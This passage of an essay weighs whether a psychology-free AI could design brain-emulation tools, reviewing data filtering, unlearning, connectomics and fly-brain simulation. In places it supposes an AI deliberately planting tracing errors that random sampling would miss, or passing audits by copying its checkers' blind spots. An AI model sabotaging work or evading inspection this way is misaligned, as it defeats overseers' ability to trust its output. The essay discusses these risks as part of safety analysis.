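In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep biology. They used a small classifier to hide individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents. For example, a news story about growing vegetables could stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning.

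The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as that model did. To match a model trained with whole-document filtering, it needed about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for a plan that depends on a very large model.

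Shah feared that a much more capable AI would learn about people quickly once it had a reason to. Experiments on relearning give some idea of how quickly a model can fill a gap when it is given the text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine, then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. After document filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

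They got a better result by suppressing the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one reversed step, which made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They compared this with token filtering and with RMU, a form of unlearning (removing knowledge from a finished model) that pushes the model's internal representation of a subject towards random noise. The table shows how much each method increased the largest models' penalty compared with an unfiltered model. The penalty is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct answer.

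| Method | Extra penalty, medical questions | Extra penalty, biology questions | Extra penalty, general questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2,090,000 |

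Before fine-tuning, the model treated with RMU appears to know the least about medicine, but it catches up almost as fast as the model trained with filtering alone. An inspector who tested only the AI's current knowledge could therefore easily prefer the wrong method. Suppression lasts about twenty times as long as filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest models. Even so, two million tokens is only about twenty novels.

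These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose, which it can probably do in part by picking up vocabulary and style. The models also differed in size and in the subject removed. For psychology, the faster figure may be the better guide. An AI might need to learn many facts to answer exam questions about memory, but it could manipulate someone with only a good general sense of how people talk and react.

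Rathi and Radford say the trend with size might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of samples that the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool. Their largest model is far too small to settle this. They add that filtering would still have some value, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, and monitors could read that reasoning. An AI that has to work out psychology from scratch may likewise produce more reasoning for monitors to read than one that already knows it, provided it reasons in a form people can read.

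### Why psychology is harder to remove

The virology in *Deep Ignorance* was mostly in documents with telltale words, but knowledge of people is spread throughout the text, because people wrote nearly all of it. A neuroscience paper on fear may begin with ion channels and end with how long a mouse freezes when it hears a tone. Its introduction is also written to persuade reviewers that the question matters. A programmer who writes the comment "do not simplify this, it looks wrong but it works" is predicting what the next programmer will do. Even plain instructions show what their author expected readers to get wrong.

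Cleaner data also contains traces of people. AlphaFold learnt from protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. Their choice of which proteins to study reveals something about human interests, though surely not enough to help an AI manipulate anyone. No one knows how many such traces a capable AI would need to do that.

An AI trained on a technical library might learn some psychology even if the library contains only scraps of it. Something similar happened with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Rathi and Radford recall that it was trained on English documents, a few of which contained bits of French, such as a quoted phrase in the middle of a sentence. The model still learned some basic French.

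A classifier would also have trouble deciding what to remove. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that would improve a model's medical ability, but they trained their classifier to recognise medical knowledge. These usually overlap, though some text that improves medical ability might contain no obvious medical content. The mismatch is likely to be much greater for psychology. A textbook on auctions or a collection of beginners' chess games could teach an AI a good deal about human error without mentioning the mind. Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling mistakes by deliberately reversing some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering significantly less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but that worsened performance on everything else.

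O'Brien and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They examined models whose makers had filtered out toxic writing and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Psychology has some of both. Facts about how a sedative affects memory are precise and easy to find, but an AI could learn from almost any story or argument to tell when a reader is becoming suspicious.

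Removing psychology could also damage the AI's knowledge of neuroscience, the subject it most needs. In the table above, every method did more harm to biology, the field closest to medicine, than to general knowledge, and neuroscience is the field closest to psychology. An emulation project might accept an AI that is slightly worse at history, but not one that is worse at neuroscience. A filter that spares neuroscience will let some psychology through.

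Knowledge of people would also be easier to relearn than a dangerous scientific subject. O'Brien and colleagues thought that someone trying to restore such a subject might be held back by how hard it is to find good text, since their own materials had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. But material on how people think is in every novel and email archive.

None of the experiments described here tried to remove knowledge of psychology, so these difficulties are inferred from experiments on virology, medicine and toxic language. All three suggest that filtering might produce a technical AI that knows much less about people than an ordinary language model does, but that such an AI would probably still know enough to learn the rest.

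### What the AI learns on the job

An AI that starts out knowing nothing about people still has to learn what its operators want. A request for a brain scanner would include a budget and a list of available materials. If people will build and run the scanner, a good designer also needs to know how steady their hands are and which warning lights they tend to ignore. Each fact may be harmless by itself, but together they describe the operators, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that an AI can use such information without further training.

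Hobson raised a similar problem in the transcript edited by Bensinger. He thought that even if people taught an AI only to solve equations, other information about those people would leak through side channels. The order in which they tried methods might show what they found difficult. Garrabrant agreed that this would matter in the limit, but thought a system might monitor itself for such leaks and become useful before the leaks did much harm.

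An AI trained without knowledge of people might still be good at recognising that subject when it reaches it. Rathi and Radford found that a simple probe of a model's internal state could tell medical words from other words almost as well in models trained on text filtered to remove medical content as in unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. After brief training in refusing medical questions, models that had learnt from text with the medical words removed refused new medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

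This would be of limited use as the alarm that Arbital's behaviorist genie needs, because the models were probably separating familiar material from unfamiliar material, as Rathi and Radford think. Their probes did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. An inventor encounters unfamiliar material all the time, so this kind of alarm might go off at a new result in chemistry as readily as at a remark about someone's feelings. Feedback on whether an emulation behaves correctly would be an even richer source of information about people, and the operators can't simply withhold it if they want the emulation to work.

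The networks that trace neurons avoid most of these leaks because they turn images into outlines and don't need instructions in words. Developers could build a narrow system for every job that has a checkable answer and have people connect the results. But then people would do much of the inventing themselves, at human speed. That might be too slow, because the plan was to get emulations running before a careless group built something dangerous.

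## Scanning brain tissue and reconstructing its wiring

Connectomics, the mapping of nervous systems synapse by synapse, already relies on narrow tools that people connect by hand. One program aligns the microscope images, another traces the cells, and proofreaders correct the result. An AI could improve each step separately. For each step, the table lists a goal developers could set, the data the AI would learn from, and what it would need to know about people. The first three goals are possible choices, while the others are close to current practice. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel.

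| Step | What the AI optimises | Training data | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Share of membranes and synapses still intact | Images of tissue preserved in different ways | How human tissue decays |
| Cutting or expansion | Few lost slices, little distortion | Measurements of damage | None beyond tissue |
| Imaging | Sharpness and speed | Physics simulations, test images | None beyond tissue |
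| Alignment | Agreement between neighbouring images | The images themselves | None |
| Tracing | Which voxels belong to the same cell | Small volumes traced by hand | None, apart from traces of the annotators' habits |
| Finding synapses | Where each synapse is | Marked examples or protein labels | As for tracing |
| Cell typing | Agreement with known cell types | Cell shapes, protein labels | None beyond tissue |
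| Proofreading | Correct decisions to split or join pieces | Experts' past corrections | None, but the experts' habits may leak in |

### Preserving, cutting and imaging

A brain begins to break down soon after its blood supply stops. In animal experiments, researchers avoid this by pumping fixative through the brain as they kill the animal. The largest piece of human brain imaged well enough to show its synapses came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Whole human brains are harder to prepare. Zanichelli and colleagues report that slabs about a millimetre thick give reliable results, but that smooth slabs are harder to cut from bigger brains. An AI could design better fixatives and knives with a goal as simple as keeping membranes unbroken across a cut.

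Electron microscopy is the most established way to image synapses. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and researchers usually want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. Some machines repeatedly cut or burn away the surface of the block and photograph the newly exposed surface, which destroys each layer. In array tomography, technicians instead collect the slices on tape or a silicon wafer, and can stain and photograph them again later. This matters little for mice, because researchers can use another animal, but a particular person's slices may be the only chance to measure something that the first scan missed.

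Electron microscopes are also slow. The fastest use 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them would take about four years to image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same machines would need almost 10,000 years, and finishing in one year would take about 190,000 machines. Under the proposal, the AI would need to invent things like a much faster microscope, and it could measure its progress on that in voxels per second.

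Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron beam. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls small structures apart until the microscope can distinguish them. Routine methods enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used this approach to trace cells in mouse brain tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, their method, LICONN, resolves details about 20 nanometres wide and 50 nanometres deep, and takes 6.5 hours for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. It is slower than the best electron microscopes but uses a fairly cheap standard instrument. It can also show particular proteins in the same volume, whereas electron microscopy reveals very little about which molecules are present.

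X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging requires fewer cuts. A collaboration called SYNAPSE, which coordinates about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), plans to image a whole human brain. At a resolution of 300 nanometres, the images will show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a participant cites an estimate by Logan Collins that synchrotron imaging would take about a year for a human brain and a few hours for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, say that the method needs much better detectors before it can handle whole mammalian brains, and that researchers already compete for time on synchrotrons.

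### Following a cell through the images

Before a program can trace cells, it has to align the images. Poor alignment is one of the main causes of later errors, although the best methods leave real misalignments in as few as 0.06 per cent of image pairs. Even rare mistakes add up over the length of a cell. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals to other cells, crosses 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart. A program that loses the axon in one image out of 100,000 has a 39 per cent chance of losing it at least once in each millimetre.

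Older tracing programs first marked the voxels that looked like boundaries between cells, then grouped the voxels between those boundaries. In *Flood-Filling Networks*, Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016) replaced both steps with a single neural network that traces one cell at a time. A review of the field, *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019), notes that their method doesn't need an explicit boundary map.

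The network processes a block of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels, which in their images was a cube about a third of a micrometre wide, roughly the size of a synapse. Its input is the brightness of each voxel and a running estimate of the probability that the voxel belongs to the cell being traced. The estimate starts with one marked voxel, chosen to be far from anything that looks like an edge. The network fills in whatever else in the block seems to belong to the same cell. The program then finds the voxel with the highest probability on each face of a smaller box around the centre, eight voxels away sideways and four in depth. If that probability is at least 0.9, the program adds the voxel's location to a queue. It moves the block to each queued location in turn and repeats the process, keeping the earlier estimates. The cell is finished when the queue is empty.

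In training, human annotators supply the right answer for small volumes. Let mᵢ be the target for voxel i, set at 0.95 if the voxel belongs to the same cell as the starting voxel and 0.05 if it doesn't. Let vᵢ be the network's estimate. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = Σᵢ [−mᵢ log vᵢ − (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − vᵢ)],

where the sum covers all 18,513 voxels in the block. Suppose one voxel really is inside the cell. If the network estimates 0.9, that voxel adds about 0.22 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If it estimates 0.1, the voxel adds about 2.19. Every term in the sum depends only on whether a voxel belongs to one cell or another. Membranes affect the loss indirectly, because they are where cells end, but what the cell does and whose brain it came from don't affect it at all.

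The training data was just as narrow, consisting of 33 blocks of zebra finch brain with about 130 million voxels in total, or less than 0.03 per cent of the imaged volume. The tissue came from Area X, which young songbirds use to learn their songs, but the training would not teach the network anything about song.

Januszewski and colleagues took human labour into account. Tracing programs make split errors, in which one cell ends up in several pieces, and merge errors, in which different cells become one. Merges take much more work to fix by hand, so the researchers scored every stretch of a wrongly merged piece as an error. They also stopped the program from reversing a decision to leave a voxel out of a cell, even though this produces more splits. Because the researchers built their preference for splits over merges into the rules, the network needed no information about proofreaders.

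### Synapses, cell types and corrections

Other networks find the synapses, usually by learning from examples that experts have marked. LICONN suggests a way to use fewer human judgements. The team stained proteins on either side of a synapse, then used the stains as labels to train networks to predict the locations of those proteins from the structural image alone. The predictions were highly accurate on images the networks hadn't seen.

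A cell's type affects how it responds to its inputs, so the simulation will also need to include each cell's type. Protein labels identify some types directly, and shape helps to identify others. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that starts from a three-dimensional mesh of each neuron's surface. The mesh records features such as the thickness and branching of the neuron's fibres. These features also help to catch tracing errors, since an impossible branch suggests that a program has wrongly joined two cells.

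Proofreading has taken by far the most human work. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) call it the current bottleneck for mapping larger volumes and comparing several brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PATHFINDER, a recent AI system that generates many possible ways to assemble a cell's fragments, then uses a second network with a wider field of view to judge which of the resulting shapes are plausible.

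In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models could do some of this proofreading. A language model would be a poor choice for the proposal, because it would already have learnt about people from text. A narrower model may be enough. For *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues collected 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They trained one network on the microscope images and the shapes of the traced pieces, and report that it was as accurate as human proofreaders across several species.

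Training on experts' decisions reveals a little about the experts. If they tend to miss a certain kind of error, a network trained to agree with them will miss it too, and its work will look correct when they check it. This is a small version of the compromised audits that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. However, Januszewski and colleagues describe the correct answers in this field as well defined and unambiguous, which suggests the labels depend much more on the tissue than on who marked them.

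Molecular barcodes would provide an independent check on the tracing. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so a program can match two distant pieces of the same cell even when a torn slice separates them. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, combines barcodes with expansion microscopy in a method called PRISM, which lets a program correct its own tracing.

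Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give about 34 million possible barcodes. A human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, so thousands of cells would share each barcode, but duplicates mostly cause trouble when the cells are close together. If a neuron has 5,000 partners, the chance that one of them shares its barcode is about 0.015 per cent. Across the brain, this gives about 12 million ambiguous neurons, close to the 10 million that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate. They consider this favourable compared with current tracing errors, and location could resolve some of these cases. But the calculation assumes that the markers reach every neuron and spread evenly inside it, which no current method achieves.

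### The maps so far and what they cost

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. FlyWire covers the brain of a female fruit fly, and researchers have also finished proofreading the central nervous system of a male. The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain tissue each cover a single cubic millimetre. The counts below come from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

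| Dataset | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Whole fly brain, part of a nervous system of about 0.04 mm³ | about 140,000 | about 50 million | All |
| MICrONS | 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 |
| H01 | About 1 mm³ of human temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 150 million | about 100 |

The synapse counts for MICrONS and H01 come mainly from automatic detection. Proofreaders have fully checked under 2 per cent of the neurons in the mouse dataset and under 1 per cent in the human one. The datasets therefore show that a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain can be imaged, but neither is close to a finished connectome.

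In a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Jefferis and colleagues estimate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost upwards of $1 billion. They put proofreading at more than 95 per cent of a project's cost. The cost of proofreading a neuron depends heavily on its shape. A pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex, one of the hardest types, takes about 40 hours to correct, or $400 at $10 an hour, even when proofreaders follow only the nearby part of its axon. If all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain cost that much, the total would be $28 billion, though many are probably easier to correct.

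Automation could greatly reduce this cost. PATHFINDER's developers report that it lets a person proofread 84 times as much on high-quality images. That would cut the cost from $400 to less than $5 per neuron, and the total for a mouse brain to about $330 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say that others still have to confirm the gain and test whether it holds for other datasets. E11 Bio expects PRISM to cut the total cost of a whole-brain map at least a hundredfold, but this is the company's forecast about its own method. These savings would make a mouse connectome much more realistic. At $5 per neuron, though, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost over $400 billion, so a human connectome would need almost fully automatic proofreading.

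The size of the data leads to the same conclusion. H01 produced about 1.4 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) from 1.05 cubic millimetres of tissue. At that rate, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would produce about 1.6 million petabytes. If each byte is one pixel, and inspectors viewed a new screen of 8.3 million pixels every second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need about 27 million working years to see every image once. Correcting the tracing would take even longer. H01's reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, which for 86 billion neurons comes to about 150 million working years.

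People could still check random samples, which would reveal the general error rate but miss many rare faults. Suppose that one synapse in ten million is wrong in some important way. The brain's 170 trillion synapses would then include around 17 million faults, but inspectors who checked a million synapses at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. This might not matter if the errors were random, but it would matter more if the AI that designed the tracing program had introduced them on purpose. A second, independently built program or a set of barcodes would then be more useful than checking another million synapses by eye.

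### Choosing what to record

Up to this point, the AI needs only a tissue model. Deciding what the scanner should record is harder. Tavakoli and colleagues note that a brain's ability to process information depends on the molecular and functional characteristics of its cells as well as on their wiring. The scanner might need to record details such as the receptors at each synapse, the channels that control a cell's electrical behaviour, direct electrical links between cells, and the glia, which are brain cells other than neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question of which details an emulation needs as central and unresolved.

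The physicist Richard Jones argued that the basic unit of information processing in biology is the molecule. If so, a useful scan might have to record a brain in molecular detail. *Reply to Jones on Ems*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects that the same argument would apply to bones, muscles and lungs, and to systems for the brain's input and output that engineers have already emulated. This is a good reason to think that many molecular details don't matter, but it doesn't show which ones. Engineers can ignore most of a lung's chemistry because they know that its job is to exchange gases. A whole brain's job is to produce a particular person's thoughts and behaviour, so deciding what to ignore seems to require a judgement about that person.

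Researchers can postpone that judgement by working with single synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a study that would record the electrical behaviour of neurons in live mice, then use expansion microscopy to map the receptors in the same neurons after death. The study would look for the smallest set of molecular markers that predicts how a synapse behaves. An AI could do this without knowing what the synapse contributes to a thought. The simulation would have to test whether structural and molecular data can determine a whole brain's activity.

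Someone would still have to choose how accurate the predictions need to be. If leaving out one receptor changes a cell's response by 1 per cent, the emulated person might be unaffected or might slowly become more anxious. A project that needed emulated researchers for only a week might accept a risk to their mood that the researchers themselves would not. Neuroscientists could settle such questions and give the AI a list of 30 proteins to record at a resolution of 15 nanometres. The AI would learn very little about human psychology from this list.

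The list could be wrong, however, and an AI that didn't know the purpose of the scan would have trouble noticing. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* allows for this in its preferred plan, which is to map a human connectome, work out how the brain functions, and go back for any essential data the scan missed. Researchers could easily get a missing general fact about human brains by studying another brain, but for data about a particular person, they would need slices of that person's brain that the first scan hadn't destroyed.

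This plan also makes it harder to keep the AI ignorant of people. Discovering that the list was incomplete would require reverse engineering, which may take people many years, but if the AI does it instead, it may move from studying tissue to studying psychology.

### Asking for everything

Nobody would need to make a list if the AI's task were to extract all the non-thermal information it could from what Donald Hobson calls an "arbitrary lump of biochemicals". The AI wouldn't have to know that the lump was a brain. Thermal information is the exact position and speed of each molecule, which collisions scramble almost immediately. Non-thermal information is whatever lasts longer, such as the shape of a membrane or the number of receptors at a synapse.

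The amount of data is one obvious difficulty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses and that specifying each takes around 100 bits, or about 2 petabytes in total. Uncompressed images with 10-nanometre voxels would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly a million times more. Reducing the voxels to 1 nanometre, about the scale of individual proteins, would multiply this by a thousand. That would be more than a hundred times the world's total digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 16 zettabytes.

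Current compression methods can make the images 128 times smaller without harming the reconstruction of the cells, but they may discard details that an emulation needs, even though tracing the cells doesn't require them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend that early whole-brain projects keep enough raw data to show the small structures inside cells.

An AI that records as much information as possible may also miss the most important information. A chemical treatment that preserves one kind of molecule may wash out another, and a slice can survive only a limited number of rounds of staining. An AI rewarded for each bit would favour the exact outline of every membrane, which contains a huge number of bits, over the single bit that records whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Its operators could give some bits more weight than others, but they would then be choosing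 what matters again.

The word "non-thermal" also needs a time limit. Fixative holds everything in place, including molecules that would have moved a moment later, so the AI would need a model of living tissue to tell how long each feature would have lasted. A limit of one second would include traces of what the brain was doing at death, while a limit of one day would keep mostly stable structure. The operators could set this limit once, without teaching the AI any psychology, but their choice would determine how much of the person's state at death to keep.

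Hobson's idea is more practical as a rule for doubtful cases. When a measurement takes few resources and nobody knows whether it matters, the scanner should make it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain in 30 colours over about a year would produce 18 petabits of data per second, or about 140 terabits after compression. Google has demonstrated data rates of 13 petabits per second within its data centres. A project that could build fast enough microscopes could therefore record dozens of proteins, including many that might turn out to be useless, but not every molecule.

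### From mice to people

A project would probably develop its scanner on mice, and the tools would then need to work on human tissue. Tracing programs seem to adapt well to new kinds of images. The LICONN team took flood-filling networks from electron microscopy and applied them to expanded mouse tissue, with accuracy comparable to the best existing methods after manual proofreading. *ConnectomeBench2* shows that one network can learn to work on several species, but its training data included human examples, so it doesn't show that a network trained only on mice would work on human tissue.

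Some differences between the species could cause errors. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice. A program that learnt from mice what a plausible neuron looks like might "correct" an unusual human cell into a more typical one. This would be especially harmful in an emulation, which has to preserve what makes each person's brain different. Developers could reduce the problem by training the program further on human tissue from surgery, which would add information about human cells but none about what people believe or want.

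Barcoding is harder to transfer to humans because viruses have to deliver the markers while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one virus, injected into the blood, that reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. A person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, with much better viruses. The savings E11 Bio predicts may therefore be much easier to achieve in mice. Without barcodes, a human scan would have to rely on shape and on stains applied after death, so small tracing errors would matter more.

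Researchers also can't assume that a list of molecules sufficient for mice will be sufficient for people. It might support everything a mouse does and still leave out something that human language depends on. Experiments on living human brain tissue removed during surgery could help check whether the chosen molecules predict how human synapses behave. Researchers can inject current into single cells, block particular channels with drugs, and stimulate one cell while recording from another, without the AI learning anything about the patient. However, surgeons remove tissue only from certain parts of the brain, and a slice in a dish can't show how the whole brain changes over days or weeks.

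## Turning a wiring diagram into a working simulation

A scanner and a tracing program produce a list of neurons, the synapses between them and perhaps the proteins at each synapse. Turning this list into an emulation requires writing a simulator and finding the numbers that describe how each cell and synapse behaves. Finding these numbers might require knowledge of people, although writing the simulator does not.

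### What a simulator computes

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that still behaves roughly like a real cell. It works a little like a leaking bucket. Signals from other neurons raise the cell's voltage, which slowly drains back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this model to simulate the FlyWire map of the fruit fly brain. For a neuron i with voltage vᵢ and incoming signal gᵢ, the equations are

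dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

When another neuron j fires, the simulator waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight wⱼᵢ to gᵢ. The weight is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by W, the effect of one synapse, and it is negative if j inhibits its targets.

| Parameter | Value in the fly model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V_rest | −52 mV | Voltage of an undisturbed neuron, and the level after a spike |
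| Threshold | −45 mV | Voltage at which the neuron fires |
| T | 20 ms | How slowly the voltage drains |
| τ | 5 ms | How slowly an incoming signal fades |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Pause after a spike |
| W | 0.275 mV | Effect of one synapse |

An undisturbed neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold. Solving the equations shows that one incoming spike raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts per synapse, with the peak about nine milliseconds after the spike arrives. A single spike would therefore have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire. More often, a neuron fires because many spikes arrive close together. If 51 synapses each deliver 100 spikes a second, the voltage averages about −45 millivolts, the threshold.

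The connectome supplies only the synapse counts. A program can also predict from the microscope images which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier experiments and models, applied the same ones to all 127,400 neurons, and left W as the only free parameter. But real cells and synapses differ from one another. If every synapse had its own strength, the fly brain would have about 50 million unknown numbers, and a human brain about 170 trillion. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) concludes that realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connectivity.

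Some of these unknowns are hard to determine even by watching the neuron fire. Suppose that W is twice as large, and that the gap between rest and threshold is 14 millivolts instead of 7. Every change in voltage doubles, but the neuron fires at exactly the same times, so the two versions can't be told apart by their spikes. They differ only when something else affects the voltage, such as a steady injected current. A current that raises the voltage by 8 millivolts makes the first version fire but not the second.

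*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) discusses this problem, called degeneracy, in networks with fixed wiring. Neurons with very different internal parameters can behave alike on their own but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. An emulation could therefore match a person's brain activity on an ordinary day but diverge from it after a sleepless night.

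### Setting the numbers from tissue

Measuring cells and synapses directly fits the proposal best, because it needs only a tissue model. The best evidence that this can work comes from Shiu and colleagues' simulation of a fly's brain. When they made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, became active in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, it became active in only 1 of 100 runs.

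They then tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. Across all their experiments, 91 per cent of 164 predictions were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability, because a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. In the other experiments, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were right.

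The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to mild salt. The model didn't need any information about what flies like to eat.

Some of the failures have obvious causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until a signal arrives, so activating only an inhibitory neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which probably releases a neuropeptide, a chemical signal that can act far from any synapse. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever constant inhibition or slow chemical signals matter a lot.

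In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same parameter values to 172,433 neurons in a fly's brain and nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways with known roles, using criteria written in advance, and only seven passed in full. In general, a group of neurons could drive its target if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of the target's input.

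One of the failures involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. It has only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neuron, counting both sides of the body, because an electrical junction also carries the signal in a living fly. The wiring map doesn't include this junction. When the team added a substitute by hand, the motor neuron began to respond once the substitute was as strong as 104 synapses per side, and from 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike. The 208 figure is consistent with the 162 synapses calculated above.

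The simulated response to smell was also wrong, in a way that would be harder to notice. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly remember smells. In the simulation, each of two test odours activated 68 per cent, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. One neuron that should inhibit these cells was exciting them, because the program had predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for it. Silencing that neuron made little difference, but Minnick and colleagues got a realistic response by reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15 per cent of its original strength.

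Nothing in the connectome shows that 68 per cent is too high. The team could correct the model because other researchers had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies. An AI with only tissue data might have accepted the faulty simulation. It could reduce the risk with better measurements of single synapses, but it still couldn't tell whether those measurements had left out something important.

### Fitting the simulation to recorded activity

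With recordings of a living brain, an AI could correct such mistakes without knowing what a smell means to a fly. It would adjust the unknown numbers until the modelled neurons fired when the real ones did.

Recording every neuron in a large brain is infeasible, so it matters how many neurons the method needs recordings from. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of artificial networks that had the same wiring but different cell properties. One network stood in for the real brain, and they trained the other to reproduce its behaviour. Often the second network learnt the task but had different internal activity. Recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons could be enough to correct the second network's activity in the remaining neurons, and their theory also helps to choose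 which neurons to record. This is encouraging for emulation, but both networks used the same kind of equations, whereas nobody knows the right equations for every cell in a brain.

In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of fitting on a mammal. They built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They used wiring maps and electrical measurements of cells to limit the values the model could use. Training it on the brain's responses to brief displays of moving stripes took about 6.5 hours on one GPU. The trained model generalised to new contrasts and natural scenes.

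An AI would learn almost nothing about what a mouse or a person wants from how its brain responds to stripes. But the brain areas involved in language, planning and social judgement hardly respond to stripes. To fit a simulation of those areas, an AI would need recordings of someone talking, deciding or perhaps feeling embarrassed, along with the signals reaching the brain at the time. Its operators could withhold the conversation and supply only the neural spikes from the person's ears, but those spikes encode the conversation, and an AI that can simulate a brain could probably decode them.

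The operators could instead record the person asleep or listening to random noise. These recordings would help estimate general properties, such as how fast a cell's voltage decays. But degeneracy is again a risk, because two simulations could match perfectly during sleep and still diverge during an argument.

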